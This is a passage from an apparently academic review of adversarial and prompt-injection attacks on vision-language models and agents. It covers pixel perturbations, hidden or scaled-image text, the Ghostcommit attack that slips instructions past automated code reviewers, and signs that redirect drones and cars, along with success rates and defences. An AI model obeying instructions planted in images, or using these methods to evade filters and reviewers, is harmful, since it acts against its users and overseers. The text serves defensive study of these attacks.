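The attacker's goal still determines which method they can use. An ordinary picture can show a cat or a weapon but can't mean "comply with the next request", so feature matching suits jailbreaks only when compliance depends on what the model sees. It suits attacks on content moderation much better, because there the attacker only needs the model to mistake a prohibited picture for something harmless, such as a landscape.

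A few studies attempted both misclassification and jailbreaks, with mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues list a 2023 study of Google's Bard, by Dong and colleagues, as covering both and showing transfer. Li and colleagues give its success rate on Bard as 22%, with another 5% of images rejected. Qi and colleagues found that their images made other open models more toxic, but didn't show that those models would give useful answers to harmful requests. Misperception doesn't always transfer either, since Zhu's transferred pixel attacks made a larger LLaVA model name the chosen wrong breed only a few percentage points more often. A better test would compare feature matching with output optimisation, using the same goal, surrogates and hidden models for both.

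### A competition with a hidden model

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested transfer under a common scoring rule. In it, 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes, each shown in pictures from six cameras. Teams could alter the pictures and add a suffix to each question, but couldn't change the question itself. The first phase used a known model, DriveLM-Agent. The 21 teams in the second phase also attacked a hidden model, later revealed as Dolphins, another research model for driving. Each phase had 200 scenes.

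The score for each answer was

(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ

where a language model rated correctness from 0 to 100, image similarity ran from 0 to 1, and n was the number of characters in the suffix. A suffix of 69 characters would halve the score, so most of the leading teams relied mainly on the images.

Success on the known model poorly predicted success in the second phase. The team that came first in the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second after it adopted methods designed for transfer. The winner, which had been fifth, blurred parts of the pictures and scattered written characters across them, without using suffixes. Like the readable instructions that worked on commercial models, this method needs no surrogate. But the team that fell from first to fifth also used visible text, writing short phrases across all six views, so such text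 didn't guarantee a high rank.

The scores don't measure how much damage the attacks did, because a team that changed nothing would still score points whenever a model answered incorrectly. Ordinary mistakes by Dolphins may partly explain why the best score rose from 56.81 in the first phase to 76.63 in the second, which was supposed to be harder. The published totals also average the two models, so they don't show how well any attack transferred. Teams could submit twice a day for about three weeks, and any scores they saw during that time would have given them indirect information about the hidden model. The competition is better evidence about which strategies still work on a second model than about the risk to commercial products.

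### Interpreting results from closed systems

A successful transfer test shows that an attack got through whatever resizing and filtering a service applied on the day of the test, but not which of those steps it would survive elsewhere. Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured their success rates through the developers' APIs and gave only selected examples from the public chat websites. A chat product may handle images differently or add filters, so the measured rates don't necessarily apply to it.

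Differences between vendors are also hard to interpret. SGHA-Attack got its chosen description from GPT-4o three times as often as from Claude 3.5, which could reflect the models themselves or just how each service resizes images. Submitting the same attacks at several image sizes could help test the second possibility. The wording of failed answers may also help explain the differences. When Li and colleagues examined failures of three earlier attacks, 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's answers contained vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's. In those cases the noise had affected the model's description without conveying the target.

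Vendors have also replaced all the commercial models in these tests with newer generations. AnyAttack targeted Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and M-Attack's targets included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SGHA-Attack appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. None of the tests covers a closed model released in 2026, so the old success rates are weak evidence of whether the attacks would work on the new models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training of the same open model removed most of a jailbreak's effect, but an attack on features that many encoders share might last longer.

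A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. SGHA-Attack has a 20% success rate on GPT-4o at 8/255, so five different images would give a 67% chance of at least one success if their results were independent. An attacker with an account could run these trials privately and publish only the image that worked. The success rate would then mainly determine how many images the attacker has to make, provided the victim uses the same model version and the service processes the image the same way.

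## Reports from deployed systems, agents and machines in the physical world

When a chatbot misreads an image, its user may notice the wrong answer. An agent acts on what it reads, so a planted image can lead to a click, a code change or a steering decision before anyone checks. The attacker can be someone other than the user, such as a seller on a shopping site who posts a picture that other people's agents will see.

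The damage that untrusted content, including images, can do depends on the agent's permissions. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software development, describes agents that read comments from anonymous users while holding credentials for the code repository and permission to run commands. It uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

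The risk from a planted image is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(agent sees the image) × P(agent attempts the planted task, having seen it) × P(attempt succeeds)

Tests on agents mostly measure the last two together, because the testers put the image where the agent will see it. Reports about products show that an attack can work from start to finish, but they rarely give any of the three numbers.

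### Altered pictures on web pages and desktops

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested web agents on 200 tasks in a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could alter one of their own pictures by up to 16/256 per pixel value. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to put an item in the shopping cart or tell its user a false price. The researchers chose tasks that an agent had already completed without an attack, and started each test on the page with the altered picture.

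The agents ran on closed models, GPT-4V and GPT-4o. But some web agents also send every picture through a small open captioning model and pass the captions to the main model as text. An attacker can download the captioning model and use an output-space attack to make it write a caption the attacker has chosen.

| What the attacker changed | How the content reached the main model | Attacker's goal achieved |
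|---|---|---|
| Picture | Caption from an open captioner, to GPT-4V | 67% |
| Picture | Caption from an open captioner, to GPT-4o | 31% |
| Picture | Caption written by GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Picture | Screenshot only, to GPT-4o | 10% |
| Text of the listing | Typed text, to GPT-4o | 40% |

The captioner gives the attacker white-box access to one part of an otherwise closed system. In the GPT-4o test, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message, and the agent achieved the attacker's goal about a third as often. In both this attack and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' forced first answer, the pixels only have to get the instruction into the model's text.

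To attack agents without an open captioner, Wu and colleagues altered the picture so that its features matched the attacker's text on four public CLIP encoders. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them served the attacker's goal, but the attack succeeded only 10% of the time when the picture was a small part of a screenshot. In a simulated test, success rose from 29% to 55% as the picture grew from a sixteenth to half of the screenshot. When other text on the page described the original picture, the rates were lower, at 13% and 38%. Phone apps may therefore be easier targets, because one picture can fill much of the screen.

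Some agents check their own work, which can make an attack less or more likely to succeed. One design adds an evaluator that reviews the agent's actions and can trigger a second attempt. With GPT-4o and the open captioner, an evaluator that received only clean captions cut the attack's success from 31% to 25%, but one that received the attacker's caption raised it to 36%. A component that ranked possible actions similarly cut success to 26% or raised it to 38%. These differences are only 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

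Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate Windows from screenshots. Each agent has a parser that numbers the buttons and icons on the screen, a VLM from the Llama 3.2 family, and software that runs the commands the VLM writes. The attacker controls a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, in the desktop wallpaper or a social media post.

The target text in this output-space attack is a complete program. A 33-token program fills the computer's memory, and a 52-token program opens a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly. Aichberger and colleagues kept optimising until every token had a probability above 99%, because small errors add up over a long target.

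A patch optimised for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. It worked 31% to 100% of the time on new requests, but never on a new screen, even though the new desktop screens differed mainly in where the icons were. Patches trained on combinations of 12 requests and 12 screens took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps instead of 600 to 3,000. On new requests and screens, they worked every time when the model chose its most likely token at each step, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled from its normal probabilities. With a different screen parser, the rates ranged from 24% to 98%.

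An adversarial patch trained on three Llama 3.2 models worked on them at least 90% of the time but failed on a fourth, the base 90-billion-parameter model, even though the three included the instruction-tuned version of that model. Schaeffer and colleagues got jailbreak images to transfer between nearly identical models, but this result suggests that attacks can fail to transfer even between closely related ones.

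The tests also made it easy for the agent to see the patch. The social media post always appeared first in the feed, and Aichberger and colleagues pasted the patch into screenshots, so it didn't have to survive a platform's image compression. They argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest a hijacked agent could spread the attack like a computer worm by reposting the picture, but they left that for later work.

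### Readable instructions on ordinary websites

*VPI-Bench* (2025) uses plainly readable text and no optimisation, whereas Wu and colleagues and Aichberger and colleagues used perturbations that a person would struggle to see. Cao, Lim and colleagues built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client for the benchmark, and put malicious instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. A person would notice the text at once, but the researchers assume that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. The 306 cases include instructions to upload private files, change data on the computer and send messages.

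A majority vote of three language models determined whether the agent had completed the planted task, and the result matched human labels 95% of the time. The table gives success rates for some of the agents. Computer-use agents control the whole machine, while browser-use agents work only in a web browser.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
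| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser use | 79% | 75% | 83% | 70% | 42% |

The browser-use results are weak evidence about images, because the same instructions also appeared in the page's HTML, which these agents can read. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, yet it completed at least 70% of the planted tasks on four of the five sites. The computer-use results are more relevant because those agents work from screenshots.

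Cao, Lim and colleagues attribute the lower computer-use rates partly to defences that Anthropic builds into its models and agent framework. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only partly fit this explanation. The computer-use version did much better on the three sites with pop-ups, but no better on email and worse on Messenger. (Messenger had only 23 cases, and the two kinds of agent faced different cases.) An agent working from screenshots may simply find it easier to recognise an attack in a strange pop-up than in an email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in 64% of the Booking cases, but each Claude model did so in fewer than 16% of the email cases.

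The user's request can matter as much as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 97% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but 17% of the time when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send information looks more like part of the job if the job already involves sending messages. The attacker usually can't choose the user's request, so a single success rate for email is a poor guide to the risk to a particular user.

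### Printed signs for drones and cars

Signs in the physical world can also mislead robots. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to redirect drones and cars that use a VLM to make decisions. The signs carry ordinary words, unlike the optimised patch that Pang and colleagues tested on robot models. The attacker can query the model and knows the operator's instructions to it, but doesn't need the model's gradients.

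The attack searches for wording and colours that work across many views of a scene:

maximise Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ] over π

Here π is the sign's wording and colours, g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f gives the model's answer to the operator's instructions p, and tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer matches tᵢ and 0 otherwise. A language model first proposes short phrases, using the target's answers to earlier phrases as feedback. A search procedure then samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful and samples more like them.

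In the landing task, a drone had to choose a safe roof. DriveLM, a driving system, had to decide what a car should do at a crossing, and CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a police car. Burbano and colleagues also built a small robot car and placed another vehicle in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search.

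| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL 8B, no sign | InternVL 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The paper's introduction gives 95.5% as the highest success rate on CloudTrack, but its results tables show 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, even on the images used in the search. InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving scenes without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but followed signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading.

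The paper calls all of these attacks command hijacking, but the signs work in different ways. The driving signs carried commands. The text on the roof sign falsely stated that landing was safe, and the CloudTrack sign labelled an ordinary car as a police car, much like the classic typographic attacks on CLIP. A model taught to ignore commands in images might still accept a false label.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. With poorly chosen words, signs in optimised colours redirected GPT-4o in 6% of landing scenes and none of the CloudTrack scenes. With well-chosen words, signs in plain colours redirected it in 26% and 87%, and optimising the colours as well raised these rates to 73% and 92%. The poorly worded signs also serve as a control, showing that a sign's presence alone wasn't enough to confuse the model in these two tasks.

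In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign said so. The published rates for the car measure decisions based on photographs from its camera, not how often it crashed. For the landing attack, a flight simulation measured where the drone landed. It always landed on the safe roof without a sign, but landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign.

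A vehicle can't simply ignore written instructions either, since it has to obey road signs and workers directing traffic.

### Near-invisible text in GPT-4V

Users found similar weaknesses in commercial chatbots soon after OpenAI enabled GPT-4 to read images. In October 2023, Willison warned in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* that image input had created many new ways to carry out prompt injection. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* describes a test by Riley Goodside, who wrote an instruction in off-white text on a white image. The image would look blank to a person, but the model followed the instruction and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop.

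Daniel Feldman used a similar trick on a résumé. Outside a test, a job applicant might use it to send an employer's screening software a message that the recruiter wouldn't see. Neither example includes a success rate, but Zhu and the oncology study later measured the effect of faint text under more controlled conditions.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Goodside's text was faint but present in the image the user saw. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes text that becomes readable only after the software shrinks the image for the model.

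Suppose the software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. An attacker can write a message using only the pixels the software will keep. On a background with a brightness of 240, making one pixel in a block black lowers the block's average brightness to 225, which looks like a faint shadow at full size. In the smaller image, the block becomes one black pixel.

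Other scaling methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. The security firm Trail of Bits released a tool that concentrates its changes on the pixels with the most weight. In one example, shrinking the image turns a dark area red, which makes a message in black readable. The attacker has to know how the target product shrinks images, which Trail of Bits worked out by submitting test patterns.

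In its main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A message hidden by the scaling trick makes the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The theft also depended on the default Zapier configuration in the test, which approved every action automatically, so the assistant didn't ask for confirmation.

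Trail of Bits reports that scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. SecurityWeek notes that users of a command-line tool may never see the rescaled image. The Trail of Bits post gives no success rates and doesn't mention a response from Google.

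This attack puts an instruction in an image, but it exploits ordinary resizing software that runs before the vision encoder, so the weakness falls outside the four attack surfaces. The pixel budget is also a poor measure of the attack, because a change that looks slight at full size can be very large in the image the model receives. Scaling could deliver other kinds of attack too, and researchers had earlier used it to mislead image classifiers and poison their training data. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, raises the same concern about other processing steps, such as dithering, which reduces the number of colours in an image.

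The weakness is in the software around the model, so developers can address it without retraining. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image the model will receive.

### Instructions that code reviewers miss

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack in which instructions in an image get past the automated reviewers that check proposed code changes. Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga.

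*Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (Malwarebytes, 2026) describes an attack that begins when the attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change includes an image and AGENTS.md, a text file that projects use to guide coding agents. The text file looks harmless because it contains only an instruction to obtain a value from the image. The instruction to leak the project's secrets is in the image, and a coding agent follows it during a later task.

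The researchers also tried the same kind of attack without an image. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately caught a plain-text instruction to leak the secrets. This comparison makes Ghostcommit more informative than most product cases because it shows that the image helped the instruction get past the reviewers. A coding agent might well have followed the plain text too.

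Many projects may accept changes without substantive review. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of accepted changes in active projects had received no substantive review from a person or a program. An attacker might be able to get a malicious change into those projects without using an image.

### What case reports leave out

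These product cases are all demonstrations by researchers or curious users. They show that an image can make a real product act against its user's interests, but they don't document an attacker harming an unsuspecting victim.

These reports also leave out most of what a reader would need to estimate the risk. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, a researcher who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to publish. The published example would look the same if the attack worked every time. Even with a reliable success rate, a reader would still need to know how often agents encounter malicious images in ordinary use.

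Without a control, readers may also be unable to tell which part of an attack mattered. Trail of Bits could have submitted the same instruction as ordinary visible text, which would have shown whether hiding the text affected the model or only the user. Repeating the test with automatic approval turned off would have shown how much protection a confirmation step provides.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. DeepKeep, which sells AI security products, has publicised an image attack called InkJect but published few success rates. Its claims may be true, but outsiders can't tell from a handful of successful examples how often the attack works or whether it would work on another product.

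Model developers can fill some of these gaps, because they can run the same attack thousands of times and may have records of real use. Their system cards for new models are a natural place to publish the results. For the figures to be useful here, developers would have to report instructions in screenshots separately from instructions in text, and state whether external safeguards were on and how many attempts the attacker could make.

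## Tests of defences, surface by surface

A defence that stops pixel noise but not an instruction printed in the image is evidence that these two attack surfaces are separate weaknesses. If all four surfaces were one weakness, a defence that protected one would protect the others too.

A defence can also look strong because the attacks used to test it were weak. Some tests use only images that an attacker optimised against the undefended model. The more important result is how much of the gain remains under an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the defence.

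### Hardening the vision encoder

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. TeCoA, an early version for CLIP, trained the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with their class names. This distorted the features of things outside those classes, and VLMs that used the new encoder described even unaltered pictures less well.

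Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did without the class names. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy of the CLIP encoder. For each training picture x, it looks for a slightly altered picture z whose features differ as much as possible from those the original encoder gives x. It then trains the copy to shrink that difference:

minimise over φ: max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over z, subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

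Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the fine-tuned copy. The search for z is an untargeted representation-space attack. Since z can equal x, the loss also keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to their old values, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Caption score, clean | Caption score, 4/255 | Questions about text in images, clean | Questions about text in images, 4/255 |
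|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |

The attacker optimised the images against each hardened model, so this was an adaptive test. The stronger FARE encoder kept 40% of its clean caption score under attack, compared with 3% for ordinary CLIP. Hardening also lowered the clean caption score by 11% and clean accuracy on text in images by about a quarter.

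Forcing an exact sentence became much harder. At 4/255, attacks of 10,000 iterations succeeded in all 150 attempts on ordinary CLIP and in none on the stronger FARE encoder. This doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are no longer possible, because even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 150 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The result also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) attacked the same kind of encoder at 8/255 and succeeded 12% of the time.

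FARE gave partial protection against jailbreaks. At 16/255, Qi and colleagues' attack raised the number of successes on 40 harmful requests from 12 to 24 with ordinary CLIP, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. At 64/255, it succeeded on 36 requests with CLIP and 23 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

Publishing a hardened encoder could also make other models easier to attack. Mei and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4 worked much better with hardened CLIP as the surrogate than with ordinary CLIP.

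### Larger encoders and training the whole model

FARE's encoder has to stay close to CLIP's original features, which limits how robust it can become. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also fine-tunes CLIP, but returns to using text to guide the training and replaces class names with better text. Other researchers start with encoders adversarially trained on web-scale images and captions, then train LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them.

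Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several encoders with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The single attack optimises against one correct caption. The ensemble attack uses several correct captions, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Single attack | Ensemble attack | Questions about text in images, clean |
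|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 31.0% |
| AdvXL-G (web-scale training, then ImageNet) | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 22.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (web-scale training only) | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 39.0% |

FARE's lead over ordinary CLIP shrank from 34 points to 12 under the stronger attack. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as ordinary CLIP but kept a lead of about 40 points, with little loss on clean images. The ensemble attack still more than halved AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score.

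Malik, Naseer and Khan then applied adversarial training to the connector and language model. With ordinary CLIP, this cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the model with almost no resistance to the ensemble attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. The clean caption score fell only to 92.1 according to the paper's text, but the detailed results average 88.8. When they trained the encoder as well, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. Training the later parts of the model can therefore add some protection but can't make up for a fragile encoder.

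Adding a robust encoder beside an ordinary one doesn't work either, because the attacker can concentrate on the ordinary one. In Malik, Shamshad and colleagues' tests at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 on captions with a robust encoder alone and 18.1 with the same encoder plus ordinary CLIP.

There is less evidence on attacks that target features directly. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the similarity between CLIP's image features and its text features for class names, without a language model. Across 13 datasets, accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 was 0% for ordinary CLIP and 32.4% for FARE. TokRA would be a harder test, as it could replace the content of many images on Qwen3-VL at the same budget.

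### Hardened encoders against readable text

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues also tried three attacks on the same models, so their study is the most direct test of whether the surfaces are separate. The first two attacks use pixel noise. The third, HADES, writes harmful content into the image as text and adds a generated harmful picture. The study used the black-box version of HADES, which involves no pixel noise.

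| Attack on LLaVA | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Robust encoder (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence, 8/255 | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Toxic answers to 1,200 prompts, 128/255 | 503 | 299 | 137 |
| HADES | 62.4% | 55.9% | 48.1% |

The robust encoder stopped all the exact-sentence attacks and 73% of the toxic answers, but only 23% of the successful HADES attacks, so an encoder that resists noise does not necessarily resist text.

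The modest improvement on HADES may arise partly because the robust model is worse at reading the words in the attack's images. It answered only 24% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 44% for the model with ordinary CLIP. Poor reading isn't the whole explanation, since a third hardened encoder, Sim-CLIP, read just as badly and HADES still succeeded against it 55.8% of the time. Running HADES on AdvXLCLIP-L, which reads almost as well as ordinary CLIP, would help to separate the effect of poor reading from that of robustness.

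### Processing the image first

Compression, resizing and added noise disturb the exact pixel values that a perturbation depends on. Suppose an attack moves each pixel value up or down by 4 levels in no regular pattern. Averaging every 2 × 2 block shrinks the typical change to 2 levels. The same averaging narrows a black stroke of written text from 4 pixels to 2, which is still easy to read.

This fits the finding that JPEG compression removed most of the slant from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' images. Heavy blur also stopped many of the printed requests in the Cisco tests, but it works by making text hard to read, so a developer could hardly use it on a customer's invoice. Processing can even create an attack, as when Trail of Bits used resizing to reveal a hidden message.

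Malik, Naseer and Khan found that adding random noise to attacked images brought their features closer to the clean features, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. They argue that attacked images occupy an unstable region of feature space, and that noise pushes them back towards normal features. When LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, noise raised its scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on clean images. The linear model described earlier does not predict this benefit, because in that model the noise's effects on the score mostly cancel and barely change the attacker's gain.

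An attacker who expects noise η can optimise the average loss over many noisy copies:

minimise E[L(x + δ + η)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The noise still helped against this attack, but Malik, Naseer and Khan say the gains do not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker. They recommend noise only as a black-box defence.

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and guarantees a stable answer only for very small changes, those within a certified radius. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two most likely answers, the radius for images is about 0.32. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 moves it a total distance of 6.1, about 19 times the radius. The vote may still help beyond the radius, but without a guarantee.

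Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator, which is meant to replace the attacker's pattern with plausible detail. Researchers have tried this on optimised jailbreak images. A good generator should preserve a clear printed instruction, however, because it is a plausible part of a picture.

### Rewording the question

An image tuned to one question often fails on another. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses this weakness as a defence. A language model paraphrases the user's question and splits each version into simple questions about single visual facts. The VLM answers them all, and a vote or another language model combines the answers. Neither the paraphrasing nor the splitting uses the image, so the attacker's pixels can't influence those steps.

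If a model answers each of five paraphrases correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time if the errors were independent. They won't be fully independent, because every paraphrase is paired with the same altered image. If the attack has replaced a dog's features with a cat's, the model may report a cat however the user asks. PDA should therefore work better against output-space attacks on a single question than against attacks on features.

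Xu and colleagues report consistent gains on question answering, classification and captioning, with a small loss on clean images. Their example attack changes the model's answer to the original question. An adaptive attacker would optimise over many paraphrases and sub-questions at once, which is a form of universal training.

The full method also takes a lot of compute. With five paraphrases and four sub-questions each, it needs 20 VLM calls and 27 language-model calls. The simplest variant skips the sub-questions and needs five VLM calls and one language-model call.

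### Reweighting visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, defend against jailbreaks by changing how much each visual token counts. They start from the observation that adding an image, even a blank one, can make a model less likely to recognise a harmful request. They represent this recognition with a refusal direction d, the model's average activation on harmless prompts minus its average on harmful ones. Their method, DTR, gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights α to minimise

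f(α) · d/‖d‖ + λ‖f(1) − f(α)‖

where f(α) is the activation at the last token of the input after reweighting, and f(1) is the original activation. The first term moves the request towards the harmful side, where the model's safety training is more likely to produce a refusal. The second limits how much an ordinary request changes. About four steps are enough, and an average harmless query took 4.0 seconds instead of 3.7.

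The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 7B. AdaShield adds prompts that tell the model to check the image for harmful content, and ShiftDC corrects the model's activations by comparing the image with a caption.

| Attack image | No defence | AdaShield | ShiftDC | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 41.7% | 5.2% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| Generated picture with pixel noise | 75.3% | 1.6% | 61.3% | 2.4% |
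| Generated picture with text and pixel noise | 80.8% | 10.3% | 32.4% | 9.1% |
| Readable text (from another benchmark) | 75.5% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% |

ShiftDC has the opposite pattern to the robust encoder. It works well against readable text but poorly against a picture with added noise, probably because a caption can repeat harmful words but doesn't describe noise. The benchmarks contain different requests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 53-point gap.

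AdaShield blocked about as many attacks as DTR but impaired ordinary use more. On a related LLaVA model, it lowered the object-recognition score from 50.3 to 36.2, while DTR left it unchanged. On the same model, another defence, JailGuard, appeared to raise the success rate of attacks with random-noise images from 10.6% to 43.5%. This may indicate a problem with the test, so the comparison with JailGuard needs caution.

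DTR's adaptive test is weak because it didn't include images optimised against DTR. Jiang and colleagues removed the visual tokens with the highest or lowest weights and found that the attack lost either its meaning or its ability to avoid a refusal. They left optimised attacks to future work. JailBound might offer a starting point, because it already tunes an image and a suffix to move activations to the side that a classifier labels safe.

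DTR also relies on the model having learned to refuse the request, so it can do little when the image contains a false claim that looks harmless.

### Detecting attacks from activations

In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that monitors the vision encoder, the connector and the language model for activity along a direction estimated from examples of a simple attack. They tested this detector and two others, each set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images.

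FATA, the paper's own attack on token compression, had the lowest detection rate of the four attacks tested. It keeps the features of important patches close to their clean values, which probably leaves fewer traces for a detector to find. Its loss has no term for avoiding detectors, so an attacker who added one might evade them even more often.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a busy service. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 90% of attacks, fewer than 2% of flagged images would be real attacks.

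### Defences against readable instructions

None of the methods above teaches a model whose instructions to follow. One approach is to extract the text from every image and pass it to the filter that checks typed text. Ghostcommit suggests this could help, since the automated reviewers caught its instruction when it was plain text. But the filter has to read text in images as well as the model does, or an attacker can use faint lettering that only the model can read. It also has to inspect the resized image the model will receive.

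Developers can also train models to rank the user's instructions above any text in the content they process. Such training may explain Gemini's improvement on surgical videos, though that study can't confirm it. A typed reminder to behave ethically is a weaker substitute, and it clearly helped only one of the four models in the oncology study. Neither filtering nor ranking deals with false labels, such as the drone signs, because a label contains no instruction and the model still has to determine whether it is true.

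Asking the user for confirmation can stop an agent from acting even after an injection has worked. In Trail of Bits' demonstration of calendar data theft, automatic approval removed this protection. Confirmation can't prevent a wrong diagnosis, though, because the harm lies in the answer itself. An automatic check can backfire if it relies on the attacker's image, as the evaluator did in Wu and colleagues' web tests.

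### Defences against suffixes

Filters for improbable text should catch many GCG suffixes but few of BAP's rewritten requests. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and combines the answers. If it changed each character with 10% probability, a 100-character suffix would stay intact in about one copy in 38,000. The model could still understand the request and, with the suffix altered, would be more likely to recognise and refuse it.

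When an attack combines an image and a suffix, disrupting the suffix leaves the image untouched. Even a perfect suffix filter might therefore stop few UMK attacks on MiniGPT-4, where the image accounted for most of the attack's success, but it could block many of JailBound's attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, where the suffix contributed much more.

### Coverage of the four surfaces

In the table below, a defence counts as effective if it greatly reduced an attack's success in the researchers' own test. The table also includes what is known about adaptive attacks. A dash means only that no result above covers that combination.

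| Defence | Direct pixel perturbation | Connector features | Instructions in the image | Text suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained encoder | Effective at small budgets, including against adaptive attacks | Partly effective, tested on the encoder alone | Weak | – |
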